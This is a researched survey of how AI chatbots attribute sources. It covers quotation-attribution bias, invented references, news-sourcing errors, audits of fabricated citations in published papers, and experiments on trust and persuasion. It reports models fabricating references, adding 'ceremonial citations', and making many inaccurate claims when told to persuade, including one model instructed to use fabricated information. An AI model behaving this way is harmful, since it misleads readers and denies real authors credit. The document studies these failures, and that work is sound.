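Matching authors on fame may not be enough to isolate the effects of race and gender, because a famous author's name may rarely appear with a particular quotation. Berman and colleagues checked this for 3,188 quotations from the main set by counting web pages that had both the exact words and the author's name. The averages were similar for all four groups, and White men didn't have the highest. This makes unequal exposure online a less likely explanation, although an exact search misses paraphrases. They ran the check only for Black and White authors, so the evidence on the Latino and Asian gaps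 is weaker. Translation could affect those gaps, since a translated line may circulate in several wordings.

### Leaving the author out

A person who pastes a quotation into a chatbot often wants to know something other than who wrote it. Berman and colleagues therefore also asked the models, without mentioning the author, to briefly summarize the context in which each quotation was written. They call it "suppression" when the answer leaves the author out. In one example, GPT-5.1 correctly named the novelist Alice Walker when asked who wrote a line, but left her out when asked about its context.

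They measured this in two ways. In the first, the model saw only the quotation, and they counted answers that named nobody. In the second, the prompt also contained five quotations with their authors, including the correct pair, and they counted answers that did not name the right author. The table gives the percentages for two models on the main set.

| Model and version | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
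| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1, quotation only | 47.1 | 60.3 | 59.8 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.1, author supplied | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Llama-4 Maverick, quotation only | 29.1 | 40.7 | 37.4 | 42.1 |
| Llama-4 Maverick, author supplied | 15.1 | 20.7 | 21.1 | 25.6 |

The quotation-only figures are hard to interpret because they don't separate models that could have named the author from models that couldn't. A model that can't identify a line's author and names no one is doing what Kalai and colleagues want. "Suppression" is a harsh word for that, and Berman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the author out isn't necessarily incorrect. They are interested in whether it happens more to some groups.

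When the prompt supplies the author, ignorance can't explain a model's failure to name them. The gaps in the main set then mostly disappear for GPT-5.1 but not for Llama-4 Maverick. In the second set, GPT-5.1 still failed to name 12.1 percent of Asian authors, against 4.2 percent of White authors. Because of the cost, Berman and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on only 1,200 quotations in this version. A short instruction seems to fix the problem. When they added "mentioning the author if relevant" to the request and supplied the author, every model named the author almost every time.

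AttriBench probably understates what a current chatbot can do. Berman and colleagues switched off reasoning, the intermediate working that many models write before they answer, in every model that allowed it, and set it to low in the one that didn't. They also didn't test live web search. A model given the right author in the prompt has an easier task than one that has to search, because a search may return nothing useful or a quotation website that names the wrong person.

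### Reference lists

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics, then tried to find every reference. They found that 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 percent of GPT-4's were fabricated. Of the real references, 43 percent of GPT-3.5's and 24 percent of GPT-4's contained substantive errors.

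Rates in other tests vary widely. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli et al., 2024) reported 28.6 percent for GPT-4 and 91.4 percent for Google's Bard. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 newer models across 40 research fields and found rates from about 14 to 95 percent.

Part of this comes from the models, but definitions matter too. Chelli and colleagues counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. A real article cited with the wrong author and year would count as a hallucination in their test, but Walters and Wilder would have called it a real article with errors. Schreieder and colleagues found 300 different measures in the 134 papers they reviewed, so two published rates quite likely measure different things.

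How often a model invents references also depends on the subject. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication in Mental Health Research*, Linardon and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to review research on three mental disorders. It invented 6 percent of the references on major depression but 29 percent of those on body dysmorphic disorder, which has a much smaller literature. This roughly fits the argument about rare facts, though three disorders are too few to settle it.

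The error rate also depends on the task. A chatbot writing its own review can choose which papers to cite, so it can stick to famous ones. *CiteME* (Press et al., 2024) removes that choice by showing the model a passage from a research paper with one citation missing and asking it to name the cited work. Models without search got 4 to 19 percent right, GPT-4o with tools for searching and reading papers got 35 percent, and human experts got about 70 percent.

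Readers can learn very little from a headline such as "AI invents a fifth of its references" unless it also gives the model, the subject, what counted as an invented reference, and whether the software could search. Most of the models in these tests are now old.

### News answers

The largest test of sourcing by chatbots that search the web is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages. To rate sourcing, they checked whether the source the assistant gave supported the claims in its answer.

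"News Integrity in AI Assistants" found significant sourcing problems in 31 percent of answers. The rate was 72 percent for Gemini, 24 percent for ChatGPT, and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18 percent.

Gemini's main fault was crediting a broadcaster in words without linking to anything from it. For example, it would write "according to CBC News" above a list of five sources that didn't include CBC. Journalists marked unverifiable or incorrect claims of this kind in 54 percent of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4 percent of any other assistant's. The test may have encouraged this, because every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's sources where possible. BBC/EBU suggest that Gemini may have named the broadcaster to comply with the request, without linking to its content. People who ask about the news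 without such a request might see fewer of these claims.

The other faults are closer to the four errors in the dissonance example. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT produced links to pages that didn't exist. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed a dead link to its site would think it had quietly removed a story. More often the page existed but didn't contain the claim. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called these "ceremonial citations", added to give an impression of research. In an answer about the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three of them, and one of the unused articles was about a mumps outbreak in 2012.

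AI models got quotations wrong even when they had the right source. ChatGPT said Volodymyr Zelensky had called Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair", but it cited an article that correctly attributed the words to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12 percent had significant problems with those quotations, including altered wording and quotations that the journalists couldn't find anywhere.

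The journalists who rated the answers work for organizations with a stake in the result. The broadcasters want AI companies to link to them more prominently, and CBC/Radio-Canada is suing OpenAI over copyright. Deciding which problems are "significant" is also partly a matter of judgment. But the raters found many dead links and misattributed quotations, which outsiders can check.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so it could compare its own results over six months. The share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51 to 37 percent. The share with significant sourcing problems fell from 27 to 10 percent for Copilot but stayed at about 47 percent for Gemini. The first round used paid or business versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, so the improvement may be larger than it looks. The samples were small, with 362 answers in the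 first round and 237 in the second.

The assistants also declined to answer less often, refusing 3 percent of questions in the BBC's first round and 0.5 percent in the international study. BBC/EBU cite a similar finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites: chatbots failed to answer 31 percent of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard thinks search caused the change, since a chatbot that can look things up can always produce an answer.

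### Does search solve the problem?

Search clearly helps models avoid some of these errors. With search tools, GPT-4o scored well above the other models on *CiteME*, and the models in AttriBench almost always named the right author when asked if the prompt contained the name. But a model with search can still fail to find the right document, or find it and report it incorrectly.

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of excerpts from news articles. Researchers asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and link. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Grok 3 gave links to error pages for 154 of its 200 excerpts. Links can fail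 even when a tool uses search, because the model can still generate a web address token by token, as it does other text, unless the software restricts it to addresses that the search returned.

In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the sources that AI models cite support their answers to medical questions. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources did not support about 30 percent of individual statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. These figures are approximate because another AI model did most of the checking, and its verdicts matched those of doctors 88 percent of the time.

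The evidence fits the idea that search replaces invented sources with real ones that don't support the claim, but doesn't quite establish it. Models without search may misreport real sources just as often, with the invented ones attracting more attention. To find out, researchers would need to give one model the same questions with search on and off, and read every source it cites. Either way, a catalog check, which catches invented books, will catch a smaller share of the errors in a chatbot that searches than in one that doesn't.

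Good figures for the models of late 2026 are scarce. In July 2026 the EBU was still using its 2025 results to campaign for rules on AI, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has begun a newer series of tests. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and rated repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate and reliable, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots did not consistently attribute claims to sources, and they sometimes presented outdated information as current. Models have improved quickly at other tasks, so the 2025 error rates are probably too high for today's best products, though this does not mean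 that the errors have disappeared.

A chatbot that correctly credits a propaganda outlet may still be spreading disinformation. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reported in September that, according to the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, chatbots were passing on material from sanctioned Russian state media.

### Old ideas as new ones

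An uncredited idea has no quotation, reference or link to check. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi therefore asked 13 specialists to search for earlier work with the same content as 50 AI-written research documents in the specialists' own areas.

The experts judged that 24 percent of the documents either paraphrased an existing paper's method step for step or borrowed substantially from it, without crediting the paper. Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the earlier papers' authors to confirm the matches. Standard plagiarism software largely missed the overlap because it looks for shared wording, and the models had reworded what they borrowed.

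In an earlier experiment, Si and colleagues (2024) had 79 researchers judge proposals without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human experts, according to *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* The two findings are compatible because reviewers scoring a proposal for novelty are mostly reporting that it looks unfamiliar, and they don't search for an original as they would if told to find one.

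Fifty documents is a small sample, so if 12 are copies, the true rate for documents like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 37 percent. The experts could also have missed sources, which would make the measured rate too low. Human researchers also reinvent old ideas, often in good faith, so the share that AI adds is smaller than the measured rate, although the original researcher loses the same credit in either case.

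### From the test to the printed page

Laboratory tests measure errors in a model's output, which a writer may correct before publishing it. If a chatbot produces 100 references and 20 are invented, the laboratory error rate is 20 percent. A writer who checks nothing publishes all 20, while one who looks up each reference and removes 19 of the invented ones publishes one invented reference among 81, or about 1.2 percent.

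Some users check the references a chatbot gives them. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) reproduce part of a real conversation in which a user asks for references, tries them, and complains that one isn't working and then that another is no good. They also found that errors in a model's earlier answers can carry over into its later ones, so asking the chatbot to correct its list in the same conversation may not be the best approach.

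Most users may not check the sources an AI model cites. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. That figure can't be applied directly to books and papers, because people asking a casual question have less reason to check than an author publishing under their own name. Researchers would need to audit published work to find out how many false references survive, and run an experiment to find out whether readers notice them.

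## Audits of false references in published research

Several groups published audits of this kind in 2026. They counted false references because these are much easier to count than other falsehoods. A cited work either exists or doesn't, and software can look up its title in databases that list hundreds of millions of works. Recognizing the error in a sentence that credits Stanley Milgram with dissonance theory takes someone who knows the history of psychology, and experts might disagree about a subtler claim. Careful writers should almost never cite a work that doesn't exist, so even a few such references are a sign of trouble.

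Software also fails to find many works that exist. A title may contain a typing error or belong to a thesis that no database lists. These real works can easily outnumber the invented references, so most of the effort in an audit goes into telling the two apart.

### Subtracting the old error rate

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from four archives. Three host preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles, and the researchers took a 10 percent sample of its recent ones.

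They matched the references in four steps:

1. Software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in two large research databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1 percent of the references.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed entries that didn't look like academic works, which left 2.33 percent unmatched.
3. They cleaned up badly extracted titles and searched again, which left 1.54 percent.
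4. They looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar. A reference passed if Google Scholar had a clear match, or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

Zhao and colleagues don't treat every reference that failed all four steps as invented. Some references failed before ChatGPT existed, and the share that did so was fairly stable until late 2022. They take that share as the normal error rate of their method and attribute only the increase to AI:

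hallucination rate = unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before chatbots

Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 arXiv references were unmatched in 2021 and 1,390 in August 2025. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives an estimate of 390 false references per 100,000, or 0.39 percent. The 1,000 is made up, but 0.39 percent is the study's estimate for arXiv. This method can estimate the total number of false references without showing that any particular reference is false.

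Zhao and colleagues estimated that hallucinated references made up 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central and 1.91 percent on SSRN in August 2025. PubMed Central accounted for almost two-thirds of the August total because of its size. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. Zhao and colleagues regard this yearly figure as a lower bound because their software ignores misspellings and checks only titles.

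Most of the affected papers contain only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10 percent of references were unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched grew by 0.1 points. A small group of people generating whole papers therefore can't explain most of the increase. Heavily affected papers were more common on SSRN, where their share grew by 2 percentage points.

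### Who makes the errors, and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues compared researchers who wrote affected papers with others who had published in the same field at the same time. They looked at each paper's last author, who in many fields is the senior one. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than the comparison group. The gap was 73 percent on SSRN and 27 percent in PubMed Central. Small teams also had higher error rates than large ones. Newcomers know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice that a paper doesn't exist, and they may use chatbots more.

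By 2025 these authors had largely caught up with the comparison group in papers per year. Zhao and colleagues link this to AI making papers easier to produce, but some catching up would have happened anyway because early-career researchers usually publish more over time.

To find out who gets the credit, they matched the names in arXiv references to real researchers. Names in hallucinated references were 22 percent less likely to match anyone. The researchers who did match had 69 percent more publications and 58 percent more citations than those named in comparable real references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names. This fits Wachter and colleagues' observation that models favor text that appears often in their training data.

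When a chatbot credits an invented paper to a famous researcher, less famous researchers may lose out indirectly, because one of them may have written something relevant that the chatbot could have named instead. No true author loses credit, since nobody wrote the paper. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that the real references in affected papers also lean toward prominent authors. That would matter more, because there are far more real references.

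People credited in false references may not want the credit. Nature (2026) reports that a researcher named Cabanac found a reference to a nonexistent *Nature* paper credited to him. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. Most editors probably don't email researchers about hallucinated references, but Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* told Sarah Richardson, a professor, about one involving her work.

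### The Lancet audit

Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, began his audit after a journal editor found a nonexistent reference in a commentary he had polished with a chatbot. He told Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had checked the references after using the chatbot.

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to The Lancet, reports an audit of 2,471,758 papers that entered PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and February 2026. The papers contained 125.6 million references, and the audit covered only the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed identifier, the number that the PubMed database gives to each article it lists.

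Software fetched the article that each reference's number belonged to and compared the article's details with those in the reference. When the details differed, filters removed garbled text, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, set aside real articles with loosely abbreviated titles. The software then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If none of these listed the work, the reference counted as fabricated.

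Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 between January and mid-February 2026. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 to 56.9.

Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and estimated that about 91 percent of the references the system called fabricated really were. At that rate, the total would include roughly 360 false alarms. If these were spread evenly over the period, they would make up more than a third of the 2023 count but very little of the 2026 count, so the true increase would be steeper than the published one. Topaz and colleagues didn't estimate how many fabricated references the system missed.

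According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), 2,564 of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. In a 2025 paper on a type of urinary surgery, however, 18 of the 30 references that the system checked were fabricated. All 18 suited the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists. Review articles, which summarize earlier research, had 57 percent more fabricated references per paper than other articles, partly because they have longer reference lists. Doctors rely on review articles when they write treatment guidelines. Topaz told Lin that, at the time of the audit, journals had not corrected or retracted 98.4 percent of the affected papers.

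### Why the two estimates differ so much

Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 false references for one year, while Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 in just over three years. Both groups covered PubMed Central, so the fairest comparison is the number of false references per 100,000 checked in that archive alone.

| Estimate for PubMed Central | False references per 100,000 |
| --- | --- |
| Topaz and colleagues, January 2023 to February 2026 | 4.2 |
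| Topaz and colleagues, last quarter of 2025 | about 13 |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2025 | 270 |

The top figure is 4,046 divided by 97.1 million. It is low partly because it averages over 2023, when false references were rare. For the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues reported 51.3 per 10,000 papers. Each paper had about 39 references with a PubMed identifier, so

51.3 / (10,000 × 39) ≈ 13 per 100,000

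Comparing similar periods reduces the gap from a factor of 64 to a factor of about 20.

Much of the remaining gap may come from the references that Topaz and colleagues left out. An invented article has no PubMed identifier of its own. Their system could catch it only if a person or a program had attached another article's number to it. Without a number, it fell into the 23 percent of references that they excluded, along with the websites and books. If *x* is the rate of false references among those, both audits can be right when

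0.77 × 13 + 0.23 × *x* = 270

which gives an *x* of about 1,130 per 100,000, or 1.1 percent. That seems possible, and somebody could test it by checking a few thousand of the excluded references by hand.

The methods also err in different directions. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference only if it failed every check, so they probably missed many false ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole increase since 2022 to hallucination, so their estimate would be too high if references had become harder to match for some other reason. For example, researchers might now cite more new preprints that the databases haven't listed yet. Zhao and colleagues tested their estimate in several ways and got similar results. They also found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggests AI use, which a delay in listing wouldn't easily explain.

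The Lancet figure is best read as a minimum. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is probably closer to the true total, but it is less certain.

### Conference papers

Smaller audits can check suspicious references by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) did this for 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. Software extracted 741,656 references, selected those that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's conferences, and flagged 4,104 whose titles it couldn't find. The researchers then searched for the flagged works by hand. They counted a reference as hallucinated if they found no such work, or if they found a similar one but at least two key details in the reference, such as the authors and page numbers, matched no reliable source.

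In 2024, 20 papers (0.28 percent) had at least one hallucinated reference. In 2025, 275 papers (2.6 percent) did, and the rate reached 3.7 percent at EMNLP, the last of that year's three conferences. Sakai and colleagues stopped checking a paper once they found a false reference, so they counted affected papers rather than false references.

Most of the flags were false alarms, but papers with more flagged references were more likely to contain a false one. A false reference appeared in 5 percent of papers with one flag, 61 percent of those with four, and all ten papers with nine or more. Text extraction sometimes garbles a title, which can cause a false alarm, but it rarely garbles many titles in the same list.

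In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) looked for false references in research on teaching computing. They narrowed 113,588 references, from 5,225 papers published since 2021, to 464 candidates that they checked by hand. They counted a reference only if they could find no matching publication and could show that some detail was false, such as a page number on which no article begins. They found 30 such references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. At the field's main conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the count rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, and 2.3 percent of the 2026 papers had at least one. These numbers are small, and four papers accounted for 13 of the 17.

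Of the 30 false references, 17 gave the title of a real paper but got at least some of the authors wrong, which denies the real authors credit. One credited a 2023 paper on AI code generation to three prominent researchers who had nothing to do with it. The two large audits looked for titles that don't exist, so they would probably have missed all 17. Thirty is a small sample, but if the proportion is typical, the large audits miss more than half of all false references.

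Estimates of hallucinated references at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, depend on what counts as hallucinated. The detection company GPTZero found at least 100 hallucinated references in 51 of 4,841 papers from 2025, about 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) reported that roughly one in twenty of that year's NeurIPS papers had at least two likely hallucinated references, including real works cited with substantially wrong author lists.

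### From 17 percent to 0.14 percent

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no identifiable work. A reader asked how that figure fitted with the paper's breakdown of the failures. İlter rechecked the data and withdrew the result. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), appeared in November.

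The original software read the references from PDF files, and the extracted text often lost its spaces. Many references include a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication. When the DOI ran into the word "URL" after it, the software looked up the whole string, found nothing and recorded the identifier as invented. Of 154 supposedly broken links, 116 had extra text attached and 33 were cut short. The software also seems to have counted scraps of tables and captions as references. It extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers.

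For the new audit, İlter took the references from the files in which the authors had typeset their papers. Of the 9,012 scholarly references that could be checked, 13 (0.14 percent) were fabricated. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations that the original audit had classified as "phantoms", and nine of them were in papers that the original audit's software had failed to read.

Nine of the 13 references combined details from real publications. İlter calls these "chimeric" references. One gave the correct arXiv number for the well-known paper "Self-Refine" but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Anyone who looked up the number would have found a real paper and might not have checked the other details.

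The corrected figure is also uncertain. The published margin of error runs from 0.08 to 0.25 percent, but 11 of the 13 false references came from two papers, so a different sample of 50 papers could easily give a rate outside that range. İlter judged the doubtful cases with help from an AI assistant, and no second person checked them independently.

Zhao and colleagues' subtraction gives some protection against mistakes like the original one. If software wrongly rejects 17 percent of references from both 2021 and 2025, those errors cancel out. The subtraction doesn't help if the software's error rate has risen.

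### How false references get through

Moderators at arXiv screen papers before they go online but don't systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2 percent of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. However, arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, so 78.8 percent of the hallucinated references were still in papers it accepted.

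They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions that journals later published. The published versions still contained 85.3 percent of the preprints' hallucinated references. Because the comparison includes only accepted papers, it shows how rarely review removes a false reference, but not how often reviewers reject a paper that contains one. If some unmatched references were real works missing from the databases, editors had no reason to remove them, and the share of invented references that remained would be lower.

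Peer review may filter out some affected papers. Sakai and colleagues found flagged references in 24 to 30 percent of the public preprints submitted in the main rounds for ACL and EMNLP 2025, and in 18 to 19 percent of the papers published there. This is weak evidence because most flags are false alarms and only about a sixth of submissions were public. The organizers of ACL (2026) checked papers that had already passed review, found more than 100 that cited nonexistent work, and withdrew those papers' acceptance.

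For *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 94 researchers, 30 of whom answered as reviewers. Of those 30, 77 percent said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 80 percent had never suspected a fake one in a submission. The sample is small, but the answers are easy to believe because papers have many references, few of them are false, and checking them is slow. Half of the papers that Sakai and colleagues examined had at least 39 references, and typically only one or two in an affected paper are false. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 flagged references by hand.

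A journal's standing is also a weak predictor of its rate of false references. Among journals in PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues found the lowest rates in the top tenth by impact and the highest in the bottom tenth, but no clear pattern in between.

Once a false reference is published, the nonexistent work can get its own record in a scholarly index. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent paper on attacks against language models listed in Google Scholar, as well as a published paper that cited it. Such records make later audits harder. Zhao and colleagues, for example, accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented work would pass if enough papers copied the reference.

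### Cause, and support for the claim

Badalova and Mayr (2026) point out in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that neither of the two large audits proves that a language model produced any particular reference. An author could have copied a reference to a nonexistent paper from Google Scholar without using a chatbot. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in 0.76 to 0.98 percent of papers at eight computing conferences each year from 2020 to 2024, including the years before ChatGPT, and in 1.61 percent in 2025. Some of these references were to real works but had badly wrong details. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a real paper called "AugMix", probably from the "cite" button on a website that hosts conference papers.

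Fraud is another possible cause. According to CIDRAP, Topaz and colleagues found 11 papers in one surgical journal with the same two core authors and 15 fabricated references on unrelated topics. That pattern suggests a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts to researchers. Paper mills can also use chatbots, so fraud and AI could both be involved.

The evidence for AI as a cause is stronger for the literature as a whole. Zhao and colleagues found that arXiv subfields with more signs of AI writing had more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44), and that the same was true of individual papers. The timing fits this explanation less well. Both large audits place the sharpest rise in mid-2024, and Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay after ChatGPT's release to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper. But 200 days after the release is June 2023, so their explanation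 works only if many researchers didn't start using chatbots for references until late 2023. Preprints, which appear without that delay, also show the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came with newer tools that search the web and assemble references automatically.

None of these audits tested whether a real source supports the claim it is cited for. Zhao and colleagues believe real sources cited for claims they don't support are more common than invented ones. If chatbots that search the web invent fewer references, later audits could find fewer false references while the number of unsupported claims stays the same or grows.

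## Experiments on whether false AI writing misleads people

Researchers can count the false references in published papers through audits, but to learn whether anyone believes such errors, they have to show people doubtful text and measure their responses. Some experiments test whether people believe a chatbot's accidental errors, like the wrong name in the dissonance paragraph. Others test whether AI helps people trying to persuade or deceive. The persuasion experiments are much larger, although far more readers probably encounter accidental errors.

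### Why smooth text feels true

Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in information processing fluency. Statements that are easy to read tend to feel true. In a 1999 experiment by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, people were somewhat more likely to accept statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the color of the text stood out clearly from the background. Repetition has a similar effect. In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repeating a false statement made it more believable even to people who knew the right answer.

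How easily a statement reads is often a fair cue to whether it is true, because familiar statements are true more often than strange ones, and a writer who explains something clearly may well understand it. But a language model's fluency doesn't help a reader tell its true sentences from its false ones.

To test directly whether smooth writing makes a false claim more believable, researchers would need to show people the same claim in a smooth version and a clumsy one. Most experiments on chatbot answers vary something else, such as length or citations.

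### Confidence in chatbot answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia answered by a version of GPT-4o.

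To measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones, the researchers used

AUC = P(confidence in a random right answer > confidence in a random wrong one)

On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1, the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the models' information about which answers were doubtful did not reach them.

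In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations at three lengths and three levels of expressed confidence. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had about nine, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident but did not help them spot wrong answers. The AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

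Participants may have treated the length of an explanation as a sign of knowledge. Fluency may not explain the effect, because long explanations take more work to read than short ones. Participants were also less confident when an answer included "I am not sure", and this caution was justified. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one.

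The choice of questions exaggerates how overconfident people were in the models. The researchers deliberately included many questions that were hard for the models, which answered only 50 to 63 percent correctly, so anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people had such trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

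AI help can make people both more accurate and more overconfident. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 participants. Among those who saw a model's answer and its stated confidence, accuracy rose from 62 to 70 percent and average confidence from 69 to 85 percent, so the gap between the two grew from about 6 points to about 15. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims using a model or retrieved documents had an average confidence above 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, even in the judgments they got wrong.

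Citations also make people trust AI answers more, even when the citations are bad. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though this may be because suspicious people are more likely to check. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a randomized experiment on a representative US sample, found that links raised trust even when they were wrong or hallucinated, although participants still trusted AI search less than traditional search on average. The "ceremonial citations" that Yle's journalists complained about therefore probably do make answers more convincing.

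Readers gave these ratings of trust and confidence within minutes. The ratings don't show how many readers of the dissonance paragraph would still credit Milgram a month later, or whether they would have believed a human author's mistake just as readily.

### Persuasion and accuracy

In an early experiment on deliberate falsehood, published in 2023, Giovanni Spitale and colleagues showed 697 people true and false tweets on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. Some tweets were written by people and others by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Participants were slightly worse at spotting false tweets when GPT-3 had written them, but better at recognizing its true tweets as true.

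Later researchers let people talk to the model. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a control group, and those told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

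Models tended to be most persuasive when they made many claims that somebody could check, and the claims were then less accurate. With the instruction to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, of which 62 percent were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78 percent were accurate. In false claims per conversation, that is roughly

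25 × 0.38 = 9.5, against 10 × 0.22 = 2.2

Another AI model checked the claims, and its ratings matched those of professional fact-checkers fairly well (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81 percent of claims were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that almost 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

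Across all conditions, the researchers found no sign that more false claims meant more persuasion, once they allowed for the total number of claims. In one condition, they told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information instruction. This is weaker evidence, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The errors seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims, perhaps because the model runs out of well-known facts.

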